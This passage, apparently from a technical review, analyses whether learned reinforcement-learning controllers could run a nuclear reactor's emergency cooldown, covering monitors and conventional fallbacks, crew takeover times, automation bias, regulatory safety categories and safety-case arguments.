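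This objection has a good answer in routine operation, where the learned controller can improve performance while the fallback maintains safety. The gain is much smaller in a cooldown. Even if the learned controller could cool at exactly 52.6 °C per hour without triggering the monitor, it would finish in about 103 minutes, only five minutes sooner than a fallback that holds 50 °C per hour.

Real fallbacks and monitors are imperfect, which changes the calculation. Suppose the learned controller, left alone, would fail in a share c of accidents, and the monitor misses a share m of those failures. In a share a of the remaining accidents, it takes over without need. If the fallback fails with probability f whenever it is in control, the whole system fails with probability

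p = c·m + f · [c(1 − m) + a(1 − c)]

With c = 0.05, m = 0.1 and a = 0.1, a system whose fallback fails 2% of the time fails about 0.8% of the time overall, so adding the learned controller is worthwhile. If the fallback fails only 0.2% of the time, the system fails about 0.5% of the time, and the plant would be safer without the learned controller. The break-even point is a fallback failure rate of about 0.6%. These figures probably overstate the benefit of the learned controller, because a fallback that takes over late, after the learned controller's mistakes have worsened the plant's state, will fail more often than one in control from the start.

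The objection therefore holds only if the fallback is very good, so designers need to measure how well the fallback performs alone. None of the cooldown studies has done this. If a well-tuned PID controller failed in fewer than one accident in 200, adding a network with the failure rates assumed here would be hard to justify.

Bye suggests basing the safety claim on the traditional systems, so that plants could use learned controllers for other benefits. One of the two arrangements Beja-Battais and colleagues tested for load-following comes close to this, because a conventional program calculated the final action and used the network only for a first guess.

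ONR's 2021 report mentions the reverse arrangement, in which a learned controller takes over from conventional control for difficult manoeuvres. In a cooldown, it would act only when the conventional controller was about to fail. A learned controller could save the most plants in this role, but by then it would have no working fallback, so all the evidence for safety would have to come from the network itself.

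## Operators supervising a learned controller

When a run-time monitor misses a dangerous command, only the control room crew can stop it. Their chances of doing so depend on how much the controller may do without them, how fast the plant responds, and how closely they have been following events.

### Four ways to share control

| Arrangement | In a cooldown | Who must notice an error | Time to notice it |
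|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | The controller suggests a valve position and an operator sets it | The operator who sets the valve | Until the operator acts, while coolant keeps escaping |
| Acts after approval | The controller moves the valve once an operator agrees | The operator who approves | Until the operator agrees, with the same loss of coolant |
| Acts unless vetoed | The controller announces a movement, waits, then makes it | Anyone watching the announcement | The waiting period |
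| Acts alone | The controller moves the valve at once | The crew, from the effect on the plant | Until the plant crosses a limit |

An operator could not approve every valve movement, because Seoung and Lee's controller acts every 12 seconds and a 98-minute cooldown would need 490 approvals. The operator would have to approve a plan instead, such as cooling to 170 °C at 50 °C per hour, and the controller would then act alone within it. A veto also suits the start of the cooldown better than individual movements, because the crew can probably wait a few minutes before first opening the valve, but not before each correction.

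None of these arrangements gives the crew anything to reject if the controller wrongly does nothing. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that safety reviewers who use AI may fail to act because the AI did not prompt them, and may treat its silence as evidence. Operators could make the same mistake if they expected the controller to alert them when the plant needed a cooldown.

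Some plants already have software that works through procedures. *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) describes three types from an engineering standard. The simplest displays the text. A more capable type checks the procedure's conditions against live readings but cannot issue commands. The most capable can operate equipment and carry out sequences of steps automatically, provided that operators have the procedures and training to do those steps by hand. A learned cooldown controller could meet that condition if crews kept practising the manual cooldown.

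### A takeover budget for the cooldown

A crew can correct the controller's mistake only if

t(detect) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(act) ≤ available time

If the controller fails to start the cooldown when it should, the crew has to reach that step through the written procedures, which takes about 35 minutes. Ham and colleagues took this figure from experiments on an OPR1000 simulator and data on operators at Shin-Kori units 3 and 4. The standard post-trip actions take the first six minutes. The crew spends the other 29 on two rounds of diagnosis, the event-based procedure, and the functional recovery procedure, where the cooldown is step 13.

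In Kim and Han's simulation of a 2-inch break, the last successful start was between 30 and 40 minutes after the trip. A crew that took 35 minutes could be up to five minutes early or late. If the crew first waited ten minutes for the controller to act, it would start at 45 minutes, which is too late.

A program that only gives advice could help a great deal here. If it detected the failed injection and directed the crew to the cooldown step 15 minutes after the trip, they would gain 20 minutes without the program operating any valves. The crew would still have to work through the procedure in parallel, in case the program missed the failure.

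Medium and large breaks develop too fast for operator action to be meaningful, according to Lee et al. (2014) in *Improvement of the LOCA PSA Model Using a Best-Estimate Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis*. Operator approval or veto of the controller's actions therefore offers no protection in those accidents.

If the controller fails halfway through the cooldown, the crew has a different amount of time to respond. In the earlier example, the plant must reach 170 °C within 140 minutes of the trip. The controller starts cooling from 260 °C 30 minutes after the trip, at 50 °C per hour, until it wrongly closes the dump valve. Once the crew takes over, they cool at 55 °C per hour to catch up.

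| Minutes after the trip when the valve closes | Coolant temperature | Longest stoppage the crew can make up |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 260 °C | 11.8 minutes |
| 60 | 235 °C | 9.1 minutes |
| 90 | 210 °C | 6.4 minutes |
| 120 | 185 °C | 3.6 minutes |

An alarm set to sound when the 30-minute average cooling rate falls below 45 °C per hour will sound three minutes after the failure. If the crew then needs three minutes to diagnose the problem, one to decide and one to act, the takeover takes eight minutes, which is fast enough for a failure at 60 minutes but not for one at 90. An alarm based on steam pressure, which stops falling almost at once, might cut detection to 30 seconds and the total to 5.5 minutes. The crew could then recover from a failure at 90 minutes, but not from one at 120.

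The times for each stage are assumptions, because none of the studies described here measured how long a crew needs to take over from a learned controller. The table is also optimistic because it leaves out decay heat, which would warm the coolant while the valve was shut.

If the valve opens too far instead, the crew has even less time. In the previous section's example, the cooling rate rose from 50 °C per hour to the limit in 2.8 minutes. A crew would rarely act that quickly, so the automatic fallback must prevent this violation.

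### How crews respond when automation fails

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may increase problems with its human operators rather than solve them. The usual design leaves operators responsible for abnormal conditions. Researchers have since studied two ways this can go wrong. Operators may lose situation awareness, their grasp of what the plant is doing and where it is heading, or show automation bias, a tendency to accept the system's suggestions despite contrary evidence.

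The broadest evidence is a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced situation awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Few of the experiments used real operators in complex settings.

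Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The crews carried out procedures by hand or with increasing help from a computer. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and they found no effect of automation on workload or on how well crews handled failures.

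Wickens and colleagues object that the failure in this experiment was a valve that did not close, while the computer kept working and could well have helped a crew deal with the problem. They also argue that the awareness test covered which readings mattered, not what they were, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved.

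The objection about the type of failure matters most for a learned controller. The experiment is some evidence that a crew can manage a broken valve while the controller works properly, but little evidence that a crew can manage a controller that gives the wrong command. The sample of eight crews is also small. If automation made one crew in ten miss a failure, a sample that size would include no such miss 43% of the time.

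Fernandes and colleagues describe a 2018 simulator study that comes closer to the right test. Taylor and co-workers made the computerised procedures for the AP1000, a recent Westinghouse reactor, fail in three ways. The operators always checked the steps themselves but sometimes missed the computer's wrong indications. When the computer stopped tracking their place or shut down completely, some struggled to remember which step they had reached. A crew taking over a cooldown could lose part of its three minutes for diagnosis in the same way.

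At working plants, some operators have trusted automation too much and had trouble understanding it. At four French N4 reactors, software selects the emergency procedure based on the state of the plant. Fernandes and colleagues cite a review in which crews had difficulty understanding the software's logic and seemed to accept its recommendations when in doubt. During an incident at the Civaux 1 reactor in 1998, operators chose actions that the procedure did not require, and they lost time by working outside the system. In a study of turbine automation at Nordic plants, with 19 participants from five control rooms, operators found it hard to know what to do after an automatic sequence stopped.

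Operators can also come to trust a controller before they have enough evidence that it is reliable. In a small trial at the Halden project, a nuclear research programme in Norway, operators at first checked an automated procedure against a paper copy, but most stopped once the tool had worked as expected. This is reasonable when a tool is reliable, but it removes a check that could catch a rare failure. Training sessions should therefore include wrong commands from the controller, because operators would otherwise see it succeed almost every time.

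A crew that overrules the controller may also be wrong. In another Halden study of crews handling complex emergencies, 67% of their deliberate departures from the current procedure step had positive consequences. That is good evidence for keeping experienced people involved, but the other third of the departures did not clearly help.

None of the studies from 2025 and 2026 described here tested whether operators could catch a learned controller's mistakes in an emergency.

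### Workload and several reactors at once

Automation is easier to justify for long tasks that demand constant attention. Lee and Kim, in *Autonomous Power-Increase Operation for a Small Modular Reactor* (2026), combined if-then rules with a learned controller to raise a simulated reactor from zero to full power in 7 hours and 43 minutes. For almost five of those hours, the learned controller gradually diluted the boron in the coolant, bringing the power to 8%.

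The learned controller then held the power within 1% of that target, whereas a program with a single rule reached the target sooner but overshot it. When the reactivity signal stuck periodically, the learned controller responded late but otherwise behaved much as before, while the single-rule program went visibly off course. Lee and Kim acknowledge that more rules might have let that program settle too. No operators took part, and Lee and Kim present the work as a basis for future studies of workload.

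The benefit could be larger where one crew supervises several reactors. Suppose a grid failure trips four units that all need a cooldown, and the crew takes 35 minutes to start each one, working on one unit at a time. The crew would start the last cooldown after 140 minutes, while four controllers could start all four at the same time.

However, four copies of the same policy would share the same weaknesses. If all four failed together and the crew took over one unit at a time, at eight minutes each, the last takeover would finish after 32 minutes. Designers should therefore staff the control room for the worst simultaneous failure they consider credible rather than for the average workload. Many small reactors have passive safety features that may give the crew more time, but designers would have to show this for each plant.

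### The human baseline

A learned controller can outperform a crew without being perfect, so comparing them requires a good estimate of how often crews fail. Kim and Han estimated a 0.59 probability of missing the 15-minute deadline using human reliability analysis, which estimates the chance of an error from the task and working conditions. They accounted for diagnosis time, omitted steps, the quality of procedures and training, and chances to recover from a mistake. They did not derive the probability by counting real or simulated failures. Analysts at other plants sometimes assumed a probability of 1.

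The result depends heavily on the deadline. Suppose the median crew starts 35 minutes after the trip, about two-thirds of crews start between 26 and 47 minutes, and the logarithms of the start times follow a normal distribution. The share of crews that miss each deadline is then as follows.

| Deadline after the trip | Crews that start too late |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99.8% |
| 30 minutes | 70% |
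| 40 minutes | 33% |
| 60 minutes | 4% |

If the 35-minute estimate also applies to the Hanul units, 0.59 is too low even for the model's own strict deadline. A fair comparison has to test the crew and the controller on the same leaks, with the same working equipment, and start timing both at the same point.

Simulator exercises can check estimates of human reliability. *International HRA Empirical Study*, by Bye, Lois and colleagues, compared predictions from human reliability methods with crews' performance in simulated steam generator tube ruptures. But few crews are available for such studies. If six out of ten crews missed a deadline, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 26% to 88%. The controller's failure rate can look far more precise simply because testers can run the controller thousands of times.

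A supervised controller needs a different human estimate. If the controller fails in a share c of accidents, and the crew does not rescue a share q of those, the combined failure probability is

p = c·q

With c = 0.05, the crew would have to recover from 80% of the failures to bring p down to 0.01. An ordinary estimate of human error cannot be used for q, because the crew takes over late and a faulty sensor may have misled them as well as the controller. The formula also leaves out cases where the crew wrongly overrules a working controller.

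Fernandes and colleagues expect such numbers to be hard to estimate. Analysts have traditionally looked for steps that operators might omit, but software may now carry out those steps. Control can also pass between software and crew at many points, and each point creates another version of the accident to analyse. Nobody yet knows how much a crew's awareness depends on the number of earlier steps they did themselves.

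### Explanations of a policy's actions

If crews struggle to notice a wrong command, showing them the reasons for it might help. A saliency map marks the inputs that most influence the current command. In a simple version, the score of input xᵢ is

sᵢ = |∂u/∂xᵢ| · σᵢ

Here u is the command and σᵢ is the input's usual variation. The score measures how much the command would change if the input moved by a typical amount.

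A saliency map for the toy controller from the earlier section on proofs would always mark the cooling rate, the controller's only input. The map would be correct even if the thermometer were drifting, because the controller does respond to that reading. A saliency map cannot show whether a reading is accurate, and it cannot mark a reading that the controller does not receive, such as feedwater flow.

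Surrogate rules imitate the policy in a form that people can read, as the submarine reactor's decision tree did. That tree agreed with the policy 97% of the time at best. At that rate, a controller that made 490 decisions in a cooldown would differ from the tree about 15 times, perhaps when conditions were most unusual. The tree exposed a strange choice that engineers could study without time pressure, so surrogate rules seem more useful for review before the controller enters service than for a crew with five minutes to act.

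A true explanation can also mislead. If the steam generators were running dry, the controller might report that it was opening the dump valve because cooling was too slow. The crew would find this sensible and might not look for the missing feedwater. Fernandes and colleagues, citing the AP1000 study, note that operators may find it especially hard to detect wrong indications that match what they expect. The earlier check of feedwater flow against steam generator level would be more useful, because it points to the fault.

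Evidence that explanations help operators is weak. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed tests, on military tasks, of a leading method for showing people what an automated system is doing and why. Performance only sometimes improved as predicted, and the effects on workload were mostly weak. One study found small gains in situation awareness, and another found none. The effect size printed for those gains, η² = 0.6–0.7, would mean that the explanations accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation. The review describes the effects as small, so the intended figures were probably 0.06–0.07.

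These mixed results do not justify hiding the automation. Skraaning and colleagues also discuss the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a part was played by an automatic flight-control function that was designed to work invisibly in the background. Bye thinks that probably nobody can explain a learned system's inner workings to its users, but that designers might still be able to show the reasons for its conclusions.

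None of these tests showed saliency maps or surrogate rules to reactor crews. A useful experiment would have crews supervise a simulated cooldown in which the controller sometimes gave a wrong command, and measure how many errors they corrected before the deadline with and without explanations. To distinguish an 80% success rate from a 50% one with reasonable reliability, it would need about 39 independent trials in each group.

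## Regulation and the safety case

A plant's owner would have to show a regulator that a learned controller was safe enough before letting it move the plant's valves. The evidence needed depends mainly on how much harm a failure could cause.

### Ranking functions by importance to safety

The IAEA sorts safety functions into three categories based on how severe the consequences of a failure would be, how soon the plant needs the function, and whether it is a backup for another function. IEC 61226, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, has a similar scheme with categories A, B and C.

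| IAEA category | Nearest IEC category | Typical functions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Bring the plant under control soon after an accident, where failure would be severe | Tripping the reactor, starting safety injection |
| 2 | B | Keep the plant safe in the longer term, or stand in for a category 1 function that has failed | Aggressive cooldown after failed injection |
| 3 | C | Reduce the demands on safety systems, or help operators follow an accident | Lowering power before a trip becomes necessary |

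The aggressive cooldown probably belongs in the middle row because it substitutes for high-pressure injection, though a plant's safety analysis could place it elsewhere. US rules mostly divide equipment more simply, into safety-related equipment and everything else.

A function's safety category does not depend on the technology that performs it, so a neural network must meet no lower a standard than a relay doing the same job. A system that can interfere with a more important function must also meet the standard for that function, unless something prevents the interference. Lee's emergency policy can stop the safety injection pump, so a reviewer would have good reason to judge it by category 1 standards. Removing that output from the policy would reduce the burden of proof, but rules or operators would then have to control the pump.

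### Requirements that a learned policy can and cannot meet

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists standards that could apply to an AI system in a control room. They include IEC 60880 for category A software, IEC 62138 for categories B and C, and IEEE 603 and IEEE 7-4.3.2 for safety systems. These standards were not written with AI in mind, so developers have to work out which parts apply and how to fill the gaps.

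| Requirement | Main text | How well a learned policy fits |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can trace each requirement into the design | IEC 60880, IEC 62138 | Poorly, because no weight corresponds to a requirement |
| The software behaves predictably | IEC 60880, IEC 62138 | Well, if the weights are fixed and the random choice of actions is off |
| No single failure disables the safety function | IEEE 603, clause 5.1 | Well for hardware, with duplicate sensors and computers |
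| A protective action, once started, runs to completion | IEEE 603, clause 5.2 | Poorly, if the policy can stop injection |
| Safety systems are independent of other systems | IEEE 603, clause 5.6 | Well, if the policy cannot block the protection system |
| A different kind of backup exists where engineers cannot demonstrate high reliability | IAEA SSR-2/1, Requirement 63 | Well with a conventional fallback, poorly with a second network trained in the same simulator |

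The running time of a small network like Lee's varies little because the network carries out the same multiplications for every set of readings. This makes its timing easier to predict than that of many conventional programs. However, a reviewer can't tell what the network will command without calculating its output.

Traceability is the hardest requirement to meet. In conventional software, a reviewer can follow the cooling-rate limit from the specification to the line of code that enforces it. In a learned controller, the limit influences the reward used in training, and training sets thousands of weights together. Adelard points out that much of the usual verification depends on tracing requirements into the design, so engineers cannot carry out that verification on the network.

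In UK practice, safety computers need two kinds of evidence. "Production excellence" means the developers followed good practice at every step, and "independent confidence building" means someone else thoroughly assessed the result. Adelard finds both difficult for AI because good practice is still changing and outside reviewers can often do little more than test a trained model. It concludes that an AI component cannot currently reach the reliability of conventional software except in the simplest applications.

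A cooldown controller may be one of those exceptions. Adelard worries that nobody can fully specify the right answer for tasks such as recognising objects, but engineers can state a cooling-rate limit exactly without knowing the best valve position. If a policy has only two or 17 inputs, reviewers can also use the verification tools described earlier to prove some of its properties. The owner could then trace each requirement to a test or proof instead of a line of code, but a regulator would still have to decide whether to accept this substitute.

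### Statements by regulators

The Canadian, UK and US regulators classify AI uses by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without people. A cooldown controller that acts alone would fall in their most demanding region, where a failure could significantly affect safety and people may not have time to check the output before it takes effect. A system that only advises operators falls in a less demanding region if they can check its advice before acting on it. If an accident leaves the crew 30 minutes to act and the advice takes 20 minutes to check, the system may belong in the same region as automatic control.

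The regulators recommend the simplest technology that meets the need, with conventional systems limiting what the AI can command. They also write that no method exists to quantify an AI component's failure probability, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. This seems too sweeping for a small policy with fixed weights, because failure-free runs put an upper limit on its failure probability. But that limit depends on the simulator and the operational profile, so the regulators are right that testing alone is not enough. Their paper sets out principles and is neither a requirement nor official guidance.

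The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation has since examined two uses of AI with industry in its report *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026). One system looks for defects in X-ray images of welds, and the other helps to characterise and sort nuclear waste. Both learn from labelled examples, and neither controls a reactor. The participants found no fundamental conflict with UK rules, although the report does not represent a formal regulatory position.

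The weld system has to detect 90% of serious defects, shown with 95% confidence. Under the earlier formula, that would take at least 29 detections without a miss. In the waste-sorting project, the AI detects about 80% of the target items, while the existing manual process puts nothing in the wrong category, so a separate radiation detector would check the items the AI picks out. The Office for Nuclear Regulation reports early signs that suitable system designs could make some uses of AI demonstrably safe, but says research has not yet found a way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences.

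RegLab, an international project that runs until September 2027 (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025, *International Regulatory Sandbox*), studied AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data. About 30 people attended its Toronto workshop (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *AI in nuclear operations*). Participants concluded that explaining an AI system's output is not enough where the safety stakes are high (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*). The project report recommends working groups on good practice, with standards for verifying and validating AI among the priorities.

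The participants also considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they insisted on several different barriers, such as fixed rules or physics models that check the AI's output. A monitor on a cooldown controller follows the same principle, but the controller must choose valve positions while coolant is escaping, which the anomaly detector did not have to do.

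FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that the US NRC is rewriting the strategy for its own use of AI, with the aim of saving staff time on administration and searching for information. That strategy does not set requirements for controllers in power plants. Caroline Carusone, the agency's chief AI officer, said that for any AI plant owners might use, the NRC needs to understand what it does, what evidence supports it and how it could fail. She also said the agency should evaluate where its approach may need to change. For now, the Canadian, UK and US regulators treat existing nuclear standards as the starting point.

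### How US plants use AI now

Published examples of AI use at US nuclear plants mostly involve documents. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers new era nuclear AI* describes the Diablo Canyon plant in California as the first in the country to use generative AI, in a tool that searches its records. Futurism's *Artificial Energy* reports that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year on such searches. The owner hopes to cut each search from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*.

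The head of the company that supplies the tool told a reporter there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI "running my nuclear power plant right now". Neither his company nor the plant's owner rules out other uses later, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used at a nuclear* (2025). In a trial described in the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), AI drafted a 208-page chapter of a licence application in about a day, which normally takes a team four to six weeks.

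Some people in government and industry have much larger ambitions. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* covers a talk by a US Department of Energy official under a headline about AI replacing people in power plants. Idaho National Laboratory and NVIDIA have announced a demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI, according to POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026). These plans provide no evidence about how such a system would perform in an accident.

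### AMLAS-RL, a staged method for learned controllers

The University of York's AMLAS method guides developers in building a safety argument as they build a machine-learning system. It was designed for systems that learn from labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. They demonstrated it on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in eight unsafe zones. The vehicle's policy received 48 distance readings and set the speeds of two wheels.

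1. **Scoping.** The team describes the system and its surroundings and sets safety requirements. The vehicle had to reach the goal before its energy ran out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns these into requirements for the learned component. The policy had complete control of the vehicle, so the requirements stayed the same.
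3. **Data management.** A simulator generates the training data, so the team plans how to train and test the policy instead of collecting a dataset. A separate team writes a verification plan and keeps it from the developers.
4. **Model learning.** The developers design the reward, train the policy and test it. They ran 1,000 missions with everything placed at random.
5. **Verification.** The separate team ran 500 more random missions and 250 that began 20 to 30 cm from the obstacle. They also used 5,000 runs to build a simplified probability model, which a program checked against the requirements.
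6. **Deployment.** The team tests the policy within the complete system and logs its errors. The vehicle did not reach this stage.

Every stage contributes part of the safety argument, and a failure can send the team back to an earlier stage.

| Result | Required | Developers' tests | Random verification | Starts near the obstacle | Probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
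| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in any mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions that hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle seemed to pass until the separate team started it near the obstacle, where it failed to meet two of the three requirements. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend returning to the third stage. A team testing a cooldown controller could likewise start some runs with the plant already cooling at 54 °C per hour or with little water in the steam generators.

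The passing results were weak evidence that the vehicle met its requirements. With 1,000 missions, a 60.2% success rate is consistent with a true rate from about 57% to 63%, so the developers had not shown that the vehicle met the 60% requirement. Even a 60.4% success rate in 5,000 ordinary runs would be consistent with a true rate from 59% to 62%. The limit on steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the team compared it with the average across missions. If one mission in five spent 60 steps in those zones and the others spent about four, the average would still be below 16.

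The published formulas also contain two errors. They swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so a program that followed them literally would require collisions in at least 60% of missions. The reward formula also subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for crashing. The trained vehicle mostly avoided the obstacle, so the software presumably used the right sign. For a reactor, reviewers would need to inspect the software as well as its description.

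### A short safety case for the cooldown

A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. For the UK exercises, the Office for Nuclear Regulation used a mock case with three claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system initially meets them, and it will continue to meet them. The same three claims work for a cooldown system that combines a learned policy, a monitor, and a conventional fallback controller.

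The main claim could be that, when a small leak occurs and high-pressure injection fails, the whole system meets its safety requirements in at least 90% of demands and does not disturb the plant at other times.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover every important hazard | Review of the procedure, HAZOP, STPA and accident analysis | Nobody listed a hazard, such as a ruptured tube in the steam generator that is releasing steam |
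| The system meets them in the accidents it would face | At least 299 failure-free random runs, plus a search for failures | Real accidents include more equipment faults than the tests did |
| The simulator predicts how the plant responds to this policy | Runs on an independent code and in an integral test facility | The policy relies on an error that both codes share |
| The monitor and fallback stop dangerous commands in time | Tests with planted faults, and the fallback's own failure rate | One biased thermometer misleads the policy, the monitor and the fallback |
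| The crew can take over if the monitor misses an error | Timed simulator trials in which the policy gives wrong commands | The crew needs eight minutes and the plant allows six |
| The system cannot act when no cooldown is needed | A separate permission signal for the valves, and no control over injection | A false reading triggers the permission signal |
| The installed system stays the same as the tested one | Checks of the stored weights, and new tests after any change | The plant replaces a valve and nobody repeats the tests |

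Ibrahim and Lim's pass marks, described earlier, would help only with the second row. More runs would not settle the doubt in the third row, and a test-facility experiment would probably cost far more than the runs.

A cautious reviewer could assume that the system fails whenever a basic sub-claim is false. Suppose there is a 1.5% chance that the requirements are incomplete, and the same chance for each of three other problems: an unrealistic choice of test accidents, a wrong simulator, and an installed system that differs from the tested one. The reviewer might add 0.01 for failures that 299 clean runs could have missed and 0.012 for the equipment, the upper figure given earlier for the Hanul units:

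p ≈ 4 × 0.015 + 0.01 + 0.012 = 0.082

This is below the 0.1 allowed by the main claim. The equipment alone would exceed a target of 0.01. To meet that target even with perfect equipment and unlimited clean runs, the reviewer would have to be about 99.75% sure of each of the four points, and few people could honestly claim that much confidence in a simulator of an accident that has never happened at the plant.

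The weaker claim may be enough, since meeting it would achieve most of the possible reduction in core damage frequency in the Hanul risk model. Unwanted actions outside an accident would still need a separate limit.

### Three positions on licensing

Some people would ban learned controllers from safety functions. Their best argument is that nuclear engineers should use the simplest technology that works, and conventional controllers and written procedures already exist. The Canadian, UK and US regulators accept that in some applications the consequences of failure may be too serious to justify using AI. A ban would also be easy to enforce. However, it would apply the same rule to a policy with two inputs as to a large image-recognition network, although engineers can examine the small policy far more thoroughly. It could also rule out a controller that performed better than the crew or the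 existing automation, which can also fail.

Others would accept a learned controller if a conventional system kept its commands within a verified limit. The safety case would then depend mainly on the conventional system. This approach fits the regulators' advice on limiting AI outputs and the RegLab participants' wish for rules or physics models as a check. It works well for simple hazards, such as a command to stop the injection pump. For the cooldown as a whole, it is open to the earlier objection that a good enough monitor and fallback may leave little need for the learned controller.

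A more cautious option is to confine AI to advice. Xingang Zhao, a nuclear engineer at the University of Tennessee quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025), argues that AI should help people make decisions, not replace them. As described earlier, advice could help the crew start the cooldown sooner, but it cannot replace continual valve adjustments. Adelard warns that organisations sometimes put a person in the loop mainly to take the blame, even when that person cannot easily spot or correct the AI's mistakes.

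Different parts of the same task may suit different methods. An advisory program could detect that injection has failed, a PID controller could hold the cooling rate, and a learned policy might be used only where feedwater, steam release and pressure interact too strongly for separate controllers.

### The benefit needed over a conventional controller

UK nuclear plant owners must reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable. Adelard notes that AI could meet this test if it removed more risk than it added and the remaining risk was tolerable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects owners to compare AI with the alternatives over the system's whole life. For a learned cooldown controller, the main alternative is a well-tuned conventional controller that starts at the same time. Comparing it with today's crew working through 35 minutes of procedures would give it credit for an earlier start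 that any automatic system could provide.

Testers could compare the learned controller with the conventional one by running both on the same randomly chosen accidents and counting those that only one handled successfully. Suppose that, out of 1,000 accidents, only the learned controller succeeds in 30 and only the conventional one succeeds in 10. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it means the learned controller's failure probability is 0.02 lower. In the Hanul model, this would reduce core damage frequency by about 0.3%.

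Such a gain would have to justify the cost of experiments in a test facility, a second accident code, crew trials and new tests after every retraining. The inspection system in the UK exercise has a clearer financial benefit, with estimated savings of about £20 million on a typical new plant. A cooldown controller might never be used, so nearly all its value lies in reducing risk. The case for it would be stronger at a plant where small leaks cause much more of the total risk, or where a tuned conventional controller often fails because it cannot coordinate the equipment.
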